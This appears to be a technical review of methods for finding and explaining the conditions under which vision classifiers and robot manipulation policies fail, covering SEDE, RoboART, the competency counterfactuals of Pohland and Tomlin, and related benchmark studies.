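The team tested SEDE on two networks that classify the pose of a driver's head into nine classes and one that locates 27 landmarks on a face, such as points around the eyes and mouth. All three learned first from simulated faces and then from a mixture that included real photographs. The table gives their accuracy on real photographs and on simulated images:

| | Head pose, simple simulator | Head pose, detailed simulator | Landmarks, simple simulator |
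|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator settings | 13 | 23 | 13 |
| Real photographs in the test | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy on them | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
| Clusters of failures | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Clusters with a usable rule | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy on random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on images that fit a rule, average | 50.0% | 49.2% | 26.0% |
| Lowest and highest for one rule | 6.2–79.8% | 34.0–66.6% | 2.0–39.2% |

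For each of the 26 rules, the team rendered 500 new images with settings that fit the rule. For 25 of the rules, accuracy was significantly lower on these images than on random ones. Many slice-discovery studies lack new images, which here give clear evidence that the regions those 25 rules describe are harder for the networks, at least in the simulator.

The largest drop, from 87.0% to 6.2%, is about 80 percentage points, but the average drop across all the rules is about 30. Calling a region "unsafe" can mislead, because the network failed more often than it succeeded in only 6 of the 17 head-pose regions. A performance predictor built on these rules should therefore give each region's failure rate rather than simply forecast failure. The test also doesn't measure how many similar failures lie outside the regions.

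PaiR produced images for 27 of the 31 clusters, more than either baseline search. NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm, produced images for 23, and a version of it designed to produce varied images did so for 26, only one fewer than PaiR.

SEDE can also use the rules to improve the network, by rendering 50 new training images for each rule. The team compared this with adding the same number of random simulated images or of simulated images that HUDD had selected for their closeness to the clusters. These are the average accuracies on the real test photographs:

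| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

The gain of more than 18 points with the detailed simulator is the best evidence that the rules are relevant to real photographs, since random simulated images helped much less or did harm. However, SEDE had made the rules from failures on the same photographs used for testing. The team also retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on those photographs, which inflates the gain over the original network, though all three methods had the same advantage. All 500 head-pose photographs show one person, so we can't tell whether that improvement would carry over to other drivers.

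### Simulated faces and real ones

A SEDE rule can describe only features that the simulator can vary. SEDE found no failing images for one cluster, and Fahmy and colleagues suspect jewellery was the cause, which their simulator can't draw. Similarly, some clusters in the earlier HUDD study consisted of narrow, almond-shaped eyes, or of faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images, and no simulator setting controlled either feature. A person looking at those images could still see what they had in common, so it makes sense to inspect the original clusters even when SEDE produces a rule.

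PaiR seems to reach more clusters when the simulator has more settings. It reached only 7 of the 10 head-pose clusters with the simple simulator but all 11 with the detailed one. The networks and clusters also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings, but the team also attributes the shortfall to the simple simulator's limited settings.

SEDE may also find the wrong cause, which is harder to notice. Suppose a network fails on real drivers because sunglasses hide their eyes, and the simulator has no sunglasses. Turning the head also hides the eyes and might produce a similar heatmap. SEDE would then return a plausible rule about head angle, and the network would fail on simulated images that fit the rule. For the three networks, SEDE's images were on average 25% to 81% closer to the centre of their cluster than other failing simulated images. That result doesn't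 rule out the mistake, because the search optimises closeness.

Fahmy and colleagues tested the rules only on simulated images. They could also have tested them on the head-pose photographs, which come from a public data set that records the angle of the head in each picture. If a rule gives the right cause, the photographs in its cluster should have head angles within the rule's limits, and the network should also fail unusually often on other photographs within those limits. This test would check only the limits on head angle, but it would require no new data.

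Failure rates in the simulator don't match those on real images either. The landmark network was right on 80% of real photographs but only 43% of random simulated faces, while the head-pose networks did much better on simulated faces than on real ones. Multiplying a simulator failure rate by how often a condition occurs on the road therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the real risk.

### Newer work on triggering conditions

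A simulator that is easier than reality can give testers false confidence, and one with unrealistic flaws can cause false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap between simulation and reality, 179 of which tried to reduce it. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a smaller gap may still be too large. They call for benchmarks that run the same tests in simulation and in reality, and report how often a test fails only in simulation and how often only in reality. For SEDE, that would mean photographing volunteers in poses and light that fit a rule, and again just outside its limits.

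*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports such a comparison for driving systems, and pure simulation produced both kinds of error. One system failed in the real world but never in simulation. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system succeeded in every real run, so the fault was in its perception of the obstacles. This fault did not appear in simulation because the simulator provided ideal inputs.

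One response is to make simulated images look real. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) presents ORBIT, a method that passes simulated images through a generative network trained on real pictures, in this case of the surface of Mars. ORBIT does not require the right answers. For example, it can search for images on which the assessed network's output changes when the image is flipped. It gives an engineer realistic failing images to inspect, but no rules. Learning rules from these images would be harder than in SEDE, since the generative network may add details that no setting controls. Editing real photographs also avoids purely simulated images.

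Other researchers have automated the choice of scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to generate layouts, with features such as clutter or a narrow passage, and runs them in the Unity-3D simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the system flags the scenario as previously unknown and unsafe, and treats its written description as the explanation of the triggering condition. The description is easy to read and reproduce, but it includes everything in the scenario, relevant or not. Adding SEDE's third search, for the most similar scenario in which the software succeeds, would help narrow down which features matter.

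Conditions can also be found without an automated search. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) chooses which conditions to test by analysing how a manoeuvre can physically fail. Learning-based stunt controllers look highly reliable on the road surface and starting state they trained on, but only 16.9% of the results were acceptable over 1,152 simulated trials. The study identifies the conditions responsible for the unacceptable results.

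SEDE counts every failure equally, so a landmark error just over its four-pixel limit counts the same as one of 40 pixels. *When and How Severely* (2026), an NVIDIA study of driving models that take in images and language, argues for recording two measures per scenario: the noise level at which the model breaks its safety limit, and how severe its errors are once it does. The scenarios that tolerated the most noise were not those with the fewest severe errors, so a rule that gives only the point of failure can lead an engineer to prioritize the wrong condition.

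Simulators that are themselves learned models add another possible source of error. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) proposes that such a simulator should come with a declared range of conditions in which it is valid, and a procedure for deciding whether a failure outside that range comes from the simulator or from the system under test. The same question applies to SEDE's rules, because a network may fail on a simulated face only because the face looks unnatural. Even a simulator that passed such a test could not produce a condition that nobody had built into it or recorded in its training data. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in use, which may be how conditions like the suspected jewellery are first discovered.

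## RoboART: predicting which changes of scene will make a robot fail

SEDE can test only the conditions that a simulator can draw, and an accurate simulator for a new robot workspace can take months to build. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method from Google DeepMind that edits photographs from the robot's own cameras instead. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. RoboART takes a list of possible changes to the scene, such as blue light or a person standing nearby, and predicts how often the robot will succeed under each one, without running the robot in those conditions.

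The system being assessed is a control policy, the software that turns camera images into movements of a robot arm. It learned to pick up objects by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations, all under fixed lighting and on a pink mat. It is hard to guess which changes will harm such a policy. In hardware trials, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made little difference. One might have expected the person to cause more trouble than the table height, since the demonstrations covered many object positions.

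### From an edited photograph to a forecast

RoboART works in five steps:

1. People list the factors that might matter.
2. Imagen 3, an image generator, edits ordinary camera images to show each factor, following a written instruction. It makes four versions of each image.
3. Gemini Pro 1.5, a vision-language model, compares the versions with the original and picks the best, or rejects all four.
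4. The policy processes each edited image, and RoboART measures how far the resulting embedding lies from the embeddings of ordinary images.
5. The share of edited images that lie beyond a threshold becomes the predicted failure rate.

The distance between two embeddings *x* and *y* is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An image's unfamiliarity score is its average distance from the *k* nearest ordinary images. Suppose an edited image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the two nearest ordinary images have (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The distances are 0.04 and 0.4, so the score is 0.04 for *k* = 1 and 0.22 for *k* = 2. Because the embedding comes from the policy itself, two policies can give the same image different scores.

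RoboART sets the threshold using the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions, *R*. It scores *n* ordinary images that the policy did not train on, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)*R*, rounded up. With 19 images and a success rate of 65%, the threshold is the 13th score. A new ordinary image's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps around the 19 scores, and seven gaps lie above the 13th score, so it has a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, which equals the ordinary failure rate. This way of setting a threshold is called conformal prediction. If 90 of 100 images edited to show a new table height score above the threshold, RoboART predicts a success rate of 10%.

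This procedure matches the two rates in ordinary conditions, but the 35% of images above the threshold may not be the ones on which the robot fails. Any error in the measured success rate also shifts the threshold. The team measured that rate with 30 trials per policy, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 80%.

### Twelve changes on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies. One is a diffusion policy, which starts from random movements and refines them step by step into a plan. The other is a hybrid that can also choose a point for the arm to reach and let conventional planning software work out the path. The twelve factors were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue mat; a black or white bin; a laptop; a candle; a person; and a change in table height. For each factor, the team edited 100 images of the start of an attempt and ran each policy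 at least 20 times on the real robot, for more than 500 trials in total.

They also repeated the predictions with about 20 real photographs per factor in place of the edited ones. The table gives the results of both tests:

| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images: rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited images: average gap between predicted and real success | 0.10 | 0.19 |
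| Real photographs: rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real photographs: average gap | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A success rate measured from 20 trials is imprecise. If the true rates were all near 50%, even perfect predictions of them would miss the measured rates by 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's gap of 0.10 is therefore about as small as this test could show. The team describes a gap of 0.19 as roughly within the noise, which is fair for a single factor but not for an average over twelve.

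The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the factors with the real one, and is 1 for a perfect match. With twelve factors, a value of 0.8 means that a factor is typically about two places out. For the hybrid policy, the factors fell into three broad groups. Table height did severe harm, coloured light and mats did moderate harm, and the added objects and the person did little. If the real ranking followed these groups exactly, a forecast that gave every factor in a group the same value would score 0.9. A score of 0.8 could therefore come mostly from knowing the groups, and doesn't show that RoboART can predict whether red light is worse than green. RoboART did correctly predict that blue light and a new table height would harm the diffusion policy more than the hybrid, which a single ranking of factors for all policies could not have predicted.

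The predictions were worst for the diffusion policy, whose embedding has about 264,000 numbers, compared with 512 for the hybrid. They also depended heavily on *k* and on how many ordinary images RoboART used for comparison. Across the settings the team tried, the rank correlation for the diffusion policy ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, and the average gap for the hybrid ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. The table's results come from settings near the good end of both ranges. Someone who used RoboART to avoid hardware trials would have little evidence for choosing these settings.

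The average gap was no smaller with real photographs than with edited images for either policy, partly because there were fewer photographs. For the diffusion policy, the usual threshold classed most of the photographs as unfamiliar, so the team set it as if the ordinary success rate were 80% instead of 65%, but the gap was still 0.21. Better image generators alone would therefore probably not fix the predictions, since much of the error seems to come from treating unfamiliarity as failure.

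### The picture and the room

RoboART edits each factor in an image and tries to leave the rest unchanged. This gives its attributions a firmer basis than those drawn from crash records, where dark roads may also be fast ones. But it changes only the image, and an edit can alter more than its name suggests. For the table-height edit, the instruction asks Imagen to recolour the pink mat, and the team then zoomed in on the table to make it look closer to the overhead camera. Some of the unfamiliarity may therefore come from the colour. If the mat in the hardware trials was also a new colour, that could explain part of the fall to 10% too. The team could separate the two effects by comparing the scores of images with only the new colour and images that also have the zoom.

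Other edits change too little. When the light turns blue in an edited image, the shadows stay where they were. Imagen also edits the overhead and wrist views separately, so a new bin may have a different shape in each view. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that RoboART can't detect a change that leaves the image the same, such as a heavier object.

A large change in the room can also have little effect on the camera images. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies on a small robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The policies succeeded 20 times out of 40 at about 520 lux and 19 out of 40 at about 45 lux. In the dimmer room, the front camera's images were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. Cowling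 did not confirm this by repeating the test with the exposure locked. An editor that darkened the images to represent a dim room would have tested the policies on pictures that these cameras would not have produced.

Table height probably matters because it changes the movement the robot needs. If the gripper descends to the usual level, it stops too high or too low. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) argues that a new viewpoint or starting pose also changes which movement the robot needs for a given image. A person in the background does not change the correct movement. RoboART's score contains no information about the correct movement, so it predicted the effect of table height correctly only because the edited images also looked unfamiliar to the policy.

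### Unfamiliar scenes that a robot can handle

A policy can succeed in some unfamiliar scenes, so a measure of unfamiliarity alone will give false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured how common these are. They compared systems that monitor a robot as it works, using three simulated and two real tasks, such as folding a rope into a pretzel. One system measures the distance from the current view to the nearest cluster of familiar views, much as RoboART does. It gave a warning in 76% of the attempts that succeeded. However, it checks every moment of an attempt, so it has many more chances to give a false alarm than RoboART, which uses only the first image.

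Their own method, FIPER, adds a second signal. It asks the policy for many plans from the same view and measures how widely the planned movements spread. A clear choice between two good routes gives two tight groups, while a policy that doesn't know what to do gives a wide scatter. FIPER warns only when the view is unfamiliar and the plans are scattered. The scores below are averages over the five tasks, where accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

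| Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar view | 0.67 |
| Scattered plans | 0.74 |
| Both together | 0.78 |

FIPER caught about nine in ten failures but also gave a warning in about a third of successful attempts. RoboART could easily use the second signal too, because a policy can produce plans from an edited image without moving the arm.

### Collecting data for the weak spots

A ranking of factors can show where more training would help. RoboART predicted that blue light, the new table height and the blue mat would harm the hybrid policy most. For each of these three factors, Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations, which took roughly an hour. They then continued training the policy on 80% old and 20% new data. Success under the three conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 with the other colours of light and mat, even though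 they had collected no new demonstrations for those.

These gains are large, but they started from a low base: a sevenfold rise is possible only if the policy succeeded less than 15% of the time before. Success in ordinary conditions also improved, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. The experiment didn't include a comparison with 300 demonstrations spread evenly over all the factors, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed.

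Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, made that kind of comparison. Their objection to red teaming is that it doesn't estimate how performance will change as the data grow. The factor that does the most harm may be one that more data hardly helps. They retrain a policy with different amounts of data for a pair of factors, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to estimate the benefit of collecting more. A cheaper version replaces the measured success rate with the similarity between training and test images in the policy's embedding, a measure they took from RoboART. These are the average success rates over three simulated tasks:

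| How the team chose the new data | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts for every factor | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| All for the factor with the lowest success | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Curves from measured success | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Curves from embedding similarity | 63.2% | 66.9% |

With 100 new demonstrations, concentrating on the worst factor worked less well than an even split. Embedding similarity did nearly as well as measured success, which supports RoboART's idea that distances in the embedding contain useful information about performance. On real robots, the similarity identified the most valuable pair of factors in two of three tasks but did not always rank the other pairs correctly.

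### Factor-by-factor tests since RoboART

Other teams have since measured how single changes affect newer policies. Many use *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated benchmark that varies seven aspects of a task. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) each report results for a different policy on it, as does the study of geometric changes above. The success rates are:

| Change | *RoboSeed* | *ΔWAM* | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
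|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 66% | 61% | 70% |
| Robot's starting position | 61% | 96% | 66% |
| Lighting | 95% | 87% | 98% |
| Background | 94% | 94% | 93% |

Moving the camera did much more harm than changing the light or the background for all three policies, which fits RoboART's finding about table height. Changing the robot's starting position seriously harmed two of the policies but had almost no effect on the third, so engineers can't assume that a ranking for one policy holds for another. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in how severe their changes are, so the comparison does not establish what causes the failures. RoboART's ranking has the same weakness because it compares "extremely intense" coloured light with a few centimetres of table height, and there is no common scale for measuring the size of those changes.

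The effect of lighting or added objects can depend on which lighting change or objects are tested. In simulated tests in *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded 90–100% of the time despite changes in shadow and colour temperature and a 500-fold change in brightness. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports real trials of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on two tasks. The policy's success rate fell from 90% to 60% when the white light was dimmed and a coloured light flickered, to 45% with a checked tablecloth, and to 35% with a similar object next to the target, such as a carrot beside a cucumber. Added objects did little harm in the RoboART trials, but they were bins, a laptop and a candle, which a robot is less likely to confuse with its target. "Distractor" is therefore too broad a name for a condition, because an operator needs to know whether the added object resembles the target.

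Each of these percentages for π0.5 comes from 20 trials, ten per task. Cowling accidentally ran one block of ten trials twice in similar light. Both blocks had seven successes, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as expected by chance. The fall from 90% to 35% is too large to be explained by this kind of random variation, but the ranking of the tablecloth and the similar object is uncertain.

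All these tests start from a list that people wrote. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) tries to make such lists more complete by sorting changes according to whether they affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the movements it has to make. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) automates part of the search by altering an object's shape in simulation until a policy fails. Real copies of these shapes cut success from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and further training on them brought it back to as much as 90%. Majumdar and colleagues suggest a simpler extension, in which RoboART would add factors similar to those it had already predicted to be harmful.

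### From the first image to the whole attempt

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's next approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They call RoboART's predictions heuristic because those predictions rely on unfamiliarity in the first image. Their system also begins by editing a photograph, but it then predicts what the cameras would show as the policy moves the arm. It does this with Veo 2, a video generator that they trained further on robot recordings. The policy responds to the generated images, and after eight seconds of video a person judges whether the attempt succeeded.

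The team checked the system's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, it correctly predicted that an unfamiliar target object would hurt performance the most, followed by a new background and then added soft toys. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but that is weak evidence with so few kinds of change. The predicted success rates were too low overall.

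The videos can show how an attempt fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. An engineer who sees this knows that the policy is choosing the wrong object and can collect demonstrations to correct the problem. RoboART would show only that images with the brush are unfamiliar. The videos also showed dangerous behaviour, such as closing a laptop with scissors still on it, which the team then reproduced with real props.

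Generated video has its own errors, such as objects that appear from nowhere. Veo tends to underestimate success, but *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that other video models often overestimate it, especially where failure depends on the details of contact. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), they may show a completed grasp when the real one failed. Its own model, trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulation. Because the direction of the error varies between models, anyone who needs an actual success rate, not just a ranking, still has to run some real trials to correct for it.

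## Counterfactual images: explaining why a classifier is unsure

RoboART predicts how often a robot will fail under a named change, such as blue light. Operators often face the reverse problem, in which a classifier is unsure about a particular image and nobody knows why. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025) tested how well software can identify the reason. Pohland and Tomlin had created the problem themselves in most of their images, for instance by adding noise to a clear picture. They could therefore check those explanations against a known cause, which Allen could not do for MindfuL.

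When the classifier is unsure about an image, the method produces a counterfactual, a similar image on which the classifier would be confident. If the counterfactual is darker than the original, the original was probably too bright. A language model that accepts images then compares the two and describes the difference.

### A score for confidence and familiarity

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is often close to 1 even when the image is unlike anything in the training data. The competency score that Pohland and Tomlin (2024) introduced in *PaRCE* corrects for this by multiplying the highest probability by an estimate of how familiar the image is. The estimate comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the classifier, so it usually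 rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is

ρ = *p*_max × Σ *p*ₖ [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μₖ)/σₖ − *z*)],

where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*, *p*_max is the highest of these probabilities, and ℓ is the autoencoder's error on the image. The mean and standard deviation of that error for held-out images of class *k* are μₖ and σₖ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant *z* makes the average score on the held-out images match the classifier's accuracy on them.

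Suppose μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.01 for every class, *z* is 1, and the classifier is 90% confident. If the autoencoder's error is 0.05, the estimated familiarity is almost 1 and the score is 0.90. If the error is 0.12, the familiarity falls to 0.16 and the score to 0.14.

The score is good at detecting unfamiliar images but less useful for detecting ordinary mistakes. In simulated lunar landscapes, it separated correctly classified familiar images from images with astronauts or buildings with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the classifier's highest probability. On familiar photographs of a park, it separated right from wrong classifications with an area of only 0.58, compared with 0.67 for the highest probability. A low score therefore suggests that an image is unusual but doesn't show that the classifier is wrong, and a correct explanation of the score may not explain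 any error.

Pohland and Tomlin first tried to explain low scores with heatmaps of the unfamiliar parts of an image. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) compares five ways to make them. The best method overall hides one segment of the image at a time and has an autoencoder fill it in. A large error in the filled-in segment marks it as unfamiliar. On the lunar images, this method's heatmaps agreed with hand-made labels for 96% of the pixels.

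On photographs of German speed-limit signs, the agreement was 92%, which is a poor result. The classifier had never seen a 20 km/h sign, so the unfamiliar part was the digit 2. The reported error rates imply that this digit covers only about 4% of the image, so a heatmap that marked nothing would be about 96% accurate. Only 26% of the pixels the method marked belonged to the digit.

Like HUDD's heatmaps, these maps can't identify a cause that affects the whole image, such as too much light. On an overexposed image, the map might highlight everything, or only the parts that are hardest to rebuild.

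### Five ways to change an image

Pohland and Tomlin developed five methods for producing counterfactuals. These are the results for the speed-limit signs:

| Method | How it makes the counterfactual | Success rate | Visible change | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradient descent | Adjusts the pixels while keeping the image's appearance similar | 98% | 0.01 | 84 |
| Feature gradient descent | Adjusts the pixels while keeping the classifier's internal features similar | 96% | 0.02 | 80 |
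| Reconstruction | Passes the image through the autoencoder | 75% | 0.49 | 9 |
| Latent gradient descent | Adjusts the compressed version of the image, then rebuilds it | 100% | 0.47 | 8 |
| Latent nearest neighbour | Finds the held-out image with the most similar compressed version and rebuilds that | 91% | 0.53 | 9 |

The success rate is the share of counterfactuals with a competency score above a set threshold. Visible change estimates how different two images look to a person, and is 0 for identical images. The last column gives the distance between the counterfactuals and ordinary photographs of signs, and a lower distance means more realistic images. The low-scoring originals have a distance of 30.

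Image gradient descent looks for the changed image *X*′ with the lowest value of

*L*(*X*′) = −ρ(*X*′) + γ *d*(*X*, *X*′),

where *X* is the original image, *d* is the visible change and γ sets how much similarity matters. The search starts from the original and adjusts the pixels in small steps until the score passes the threshold. Suppose γ is 1 and an overexposed image scores 0.2, so the loss starts at −0.2. Darkening the image properly might raise the score to 0.9 with a visible change of 0.5, for a loss of −0.4. A faint pattern of altered pixels might raise the score just as much with a change of only 0.02, for a loss of −0.88. The search therefore favours the faint pattern.

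Such patterns often exist because a classifier can respond strongly to pixel changes that mean nothing to a person. Someone comparing the two images sees no difference or some odd specks, and learns nothing about the exposure. So the two methods that stay closest to the original are the least useful as explanations. On the signs, they also made the images less realistic than the damaged originals.

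The other three methods can produce only images that the autoencoder can build, and it learned to build normal ones. Their counterfactuals often correct the planted fault. Overexposed images become darker, noise disappears, astronauts vanish from the lunar surface, and the 2 on a 20 km/h sign turns into a digit from a familiar sign.

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method very similar to Pohland and Tomlin's, who later believed they were the first to explain low confidence with counterfactual images. Both methods search an autoencoder's compressed space. The 2020 method looks there for a similar input on which a classifier is less uncertain, and it was applied to images as well as tables. It searches that space because a search over individual pixels tends to find meaningless changes.

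The success rates of the three autoencoder methods are partly circular, because the competency score depends on how well an autoencoder rebuilds an image, and an autoencoder probably rebuilds its own output easily. These methods also change much more of the image than the fault. The nearest neighbour of a noisy 50 km/h sign may be a clean 80 km/h sign photographed against a different background, and the pair doesn't show which difference matters. Several counterfactuals for the same image could help, since one uncertain input can have many explanations. *δ-CLUE* (2021) presents a way to generate a varied set of them.

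### Six known causes

To test the explanations, Pohland and Tomlin used one classifier of lunar terrain and one of speed-limit signs. For each classifier, they collected 600 low-scoring images, 100 for each of six causes. For five of the causes, they altered high-scoring images by changing the brightness, contrast or saturation, adding noise, or pixelating them. The sixth cause was unfamiliar content, which was astronauts and buildings in the lunar images and 20 km/h signs in the speed-limit images. This cause is less certain than the others because they had no images of the same scenes without the unfamiliar content to compare against.

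They then asked LLaMA 3.2, a freely available language model from Meta with 11 billion parameters, to explain in one sentence what might have reduced the classifier's confidence. The prompt described the training images and the competency score. The model received either the low-scoring image alone or that image beside a counterfactual from one of the three autoencoder methods. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer gave the true cause. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the range over the three methods:

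| Cause | Moon, image alone | Moon, with counterfactual | Signs, image alone | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 19% | 35–37% | 19% | 29–31% |

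Given only the image, the model was right 19% of the time on average. It would have scored 17% by answering "pixelated" every time, since a sixth of the images were pixelated. Its answers suggest it was doing something close to this. It described an image of an overexposed sign as blurry and pixelated, and it also cited heavy pixelation for a noisy one. The 91% and 98% for pixelation are therefore weak evidence that the model recognised pixelation. Counting how often it answered "pixelated" for the other 500 images would settle the question.

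If the model answered "pixelated" by default, that would also explain why its accuracy for pixelation fell when it received a counterfactual. The second image gave it other differences to mention, which helped it identify other causes but also led it away from "pixelated" when that was correct.

Most of the overall improvement came from noise. With latent gradient descent, the model gave 102 more correct answers on the lunar images, and noise accounted for 67 of them. On the signs, noise accounted for 54 of the 65 additional correct answers. For unfamiliar content, brightness, contrast and saturation, accuracy never rose above 28%. The result for unfamiliar signs is especially poor given that the prompt listed the seven speed limits in the training data, which did not include 20, so the model only had to read the sign and check the list.

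The wrong explanations were as fluent as the right ones. For one oversaturated image, the model's explanation gave a nonexistent small blue object in the top-left corner as the cause. For a sign with too much contrast, the model wrote that the clearer image had more contrast than the original, when it had less. An operator who relied on this explanation would increase the contrast and make the problem worse.

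Software could catch some of these mistakes by testing each explanation. If the explanation is high brightness, a program can darken the image slightly and check whether the competency score rises. The reversed explanation would fail such a test, because adding contrast should lower the score further. Pohland and Tomlin suggest these adjustments to improve the classifier's predictions, but they would work equally well for checking explanations. Explanations that cite unfamiliar objects are harder to test because the software first has to remove the objects convincingly.

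### Training on the answers

Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, made its explanations far more accurate. For each classifier, Pohland and Tomlin prepared 3,000 new low-scoring images, 500 per cause, and paired each with a standard explanation such as "The original image is over-saturated." The fine-tuned model was right for 96–98% of the lunar images and 99.5–100% of the sign images.

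Counterfactuals no longer helped. On the lunar images, the model was right 98% of the time without them and about 96% with them. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that a second image may distract a model that has already learned the task.

The fine-tuned model had in effect learned to sort images into six categories and give the matching sentence. This is useful for an operator who already knows which faults to expect, but an ordinary classifier with six outputs might do as well. The test images contained only the same six causes, so the high scores don't show how the model would handle a seventh, such as fog or a dirty lens. It might well give one of its six sentences anyway. The researchers could test this by leaving one cause out of the training examples and seeing how the model explains it. They could also combine two causes in one image, since a dark photograph is often noisy too.

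### Newer language models

LLaMA 3.2 is an old and fairly small model. The closest thing to a rerun with newer models is *DistortBench*, in which Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) tested 18 models. They altered 100 photographs with 27 kinds of distortion at five strengths each, making 13,500 images. The models had to choose the right kind and strength from four options without seeing the original photograph, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

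The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 51.6% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. They averaged 60.2% individually and reached 65.7% by majority vote. A model that always recognised the distortion but guessed its strength would score 50%, because two of the four options name the correct distortion. The low scores may therefore partly reflect difficulty in judging strength. LLaMA did not have to judge strength, but it also had no list of possible answers.

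GPT-5.4 was right for 38% of the weakest distortions and 73% of the strongest, so it may do reasonably well on obvious faults. Asking models to reason before answering lowered their scores in four of five comparisons. Goyal and colleagues withheld the original photographs because comparing two images would have made the task much easier. A counterfactual is a rough substitute for the missing original, so newer models might gain more from one than LLaMA did, but *DistortBench* does not test this. Its results date from April 2026, so they may already underestimate the best models.

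### An agent that tests its own explanations

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, made testing part of the explanation process. Their system explains a vision model's general habits rather than its score on one image. For example, it might find that a model recognises vases more confidently when they hold flowers. It works in four steps:

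1. An agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks at images that receive high scores for an object, such as a teddy bear, and proposes features that might raise the score.
2. It generates new images or edits existing ones to test these ideas, then settles on an explanation, such as "educational settings".
3. A separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten images that fit the explanation and ten that show the object without the named feature. An image generator produces them, and the vision model scores them.
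4. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent examines the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In the teddy-bear example, the scores were highest when a child was playing with the bear, so the agent narrowed its explanation to that case. Most runs need only two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with planted habits. Each model combined an object detector with a second model that checks for a chosen feature and lowers the score if the feature is missing. The agent's explanations predicted the scores better after more rounds. When the planted habit was strong, a language model judged the agent's explanation closer to the truth than a competing method's in 59–62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This is a modest advantage over methods that don't test their own conclusions.

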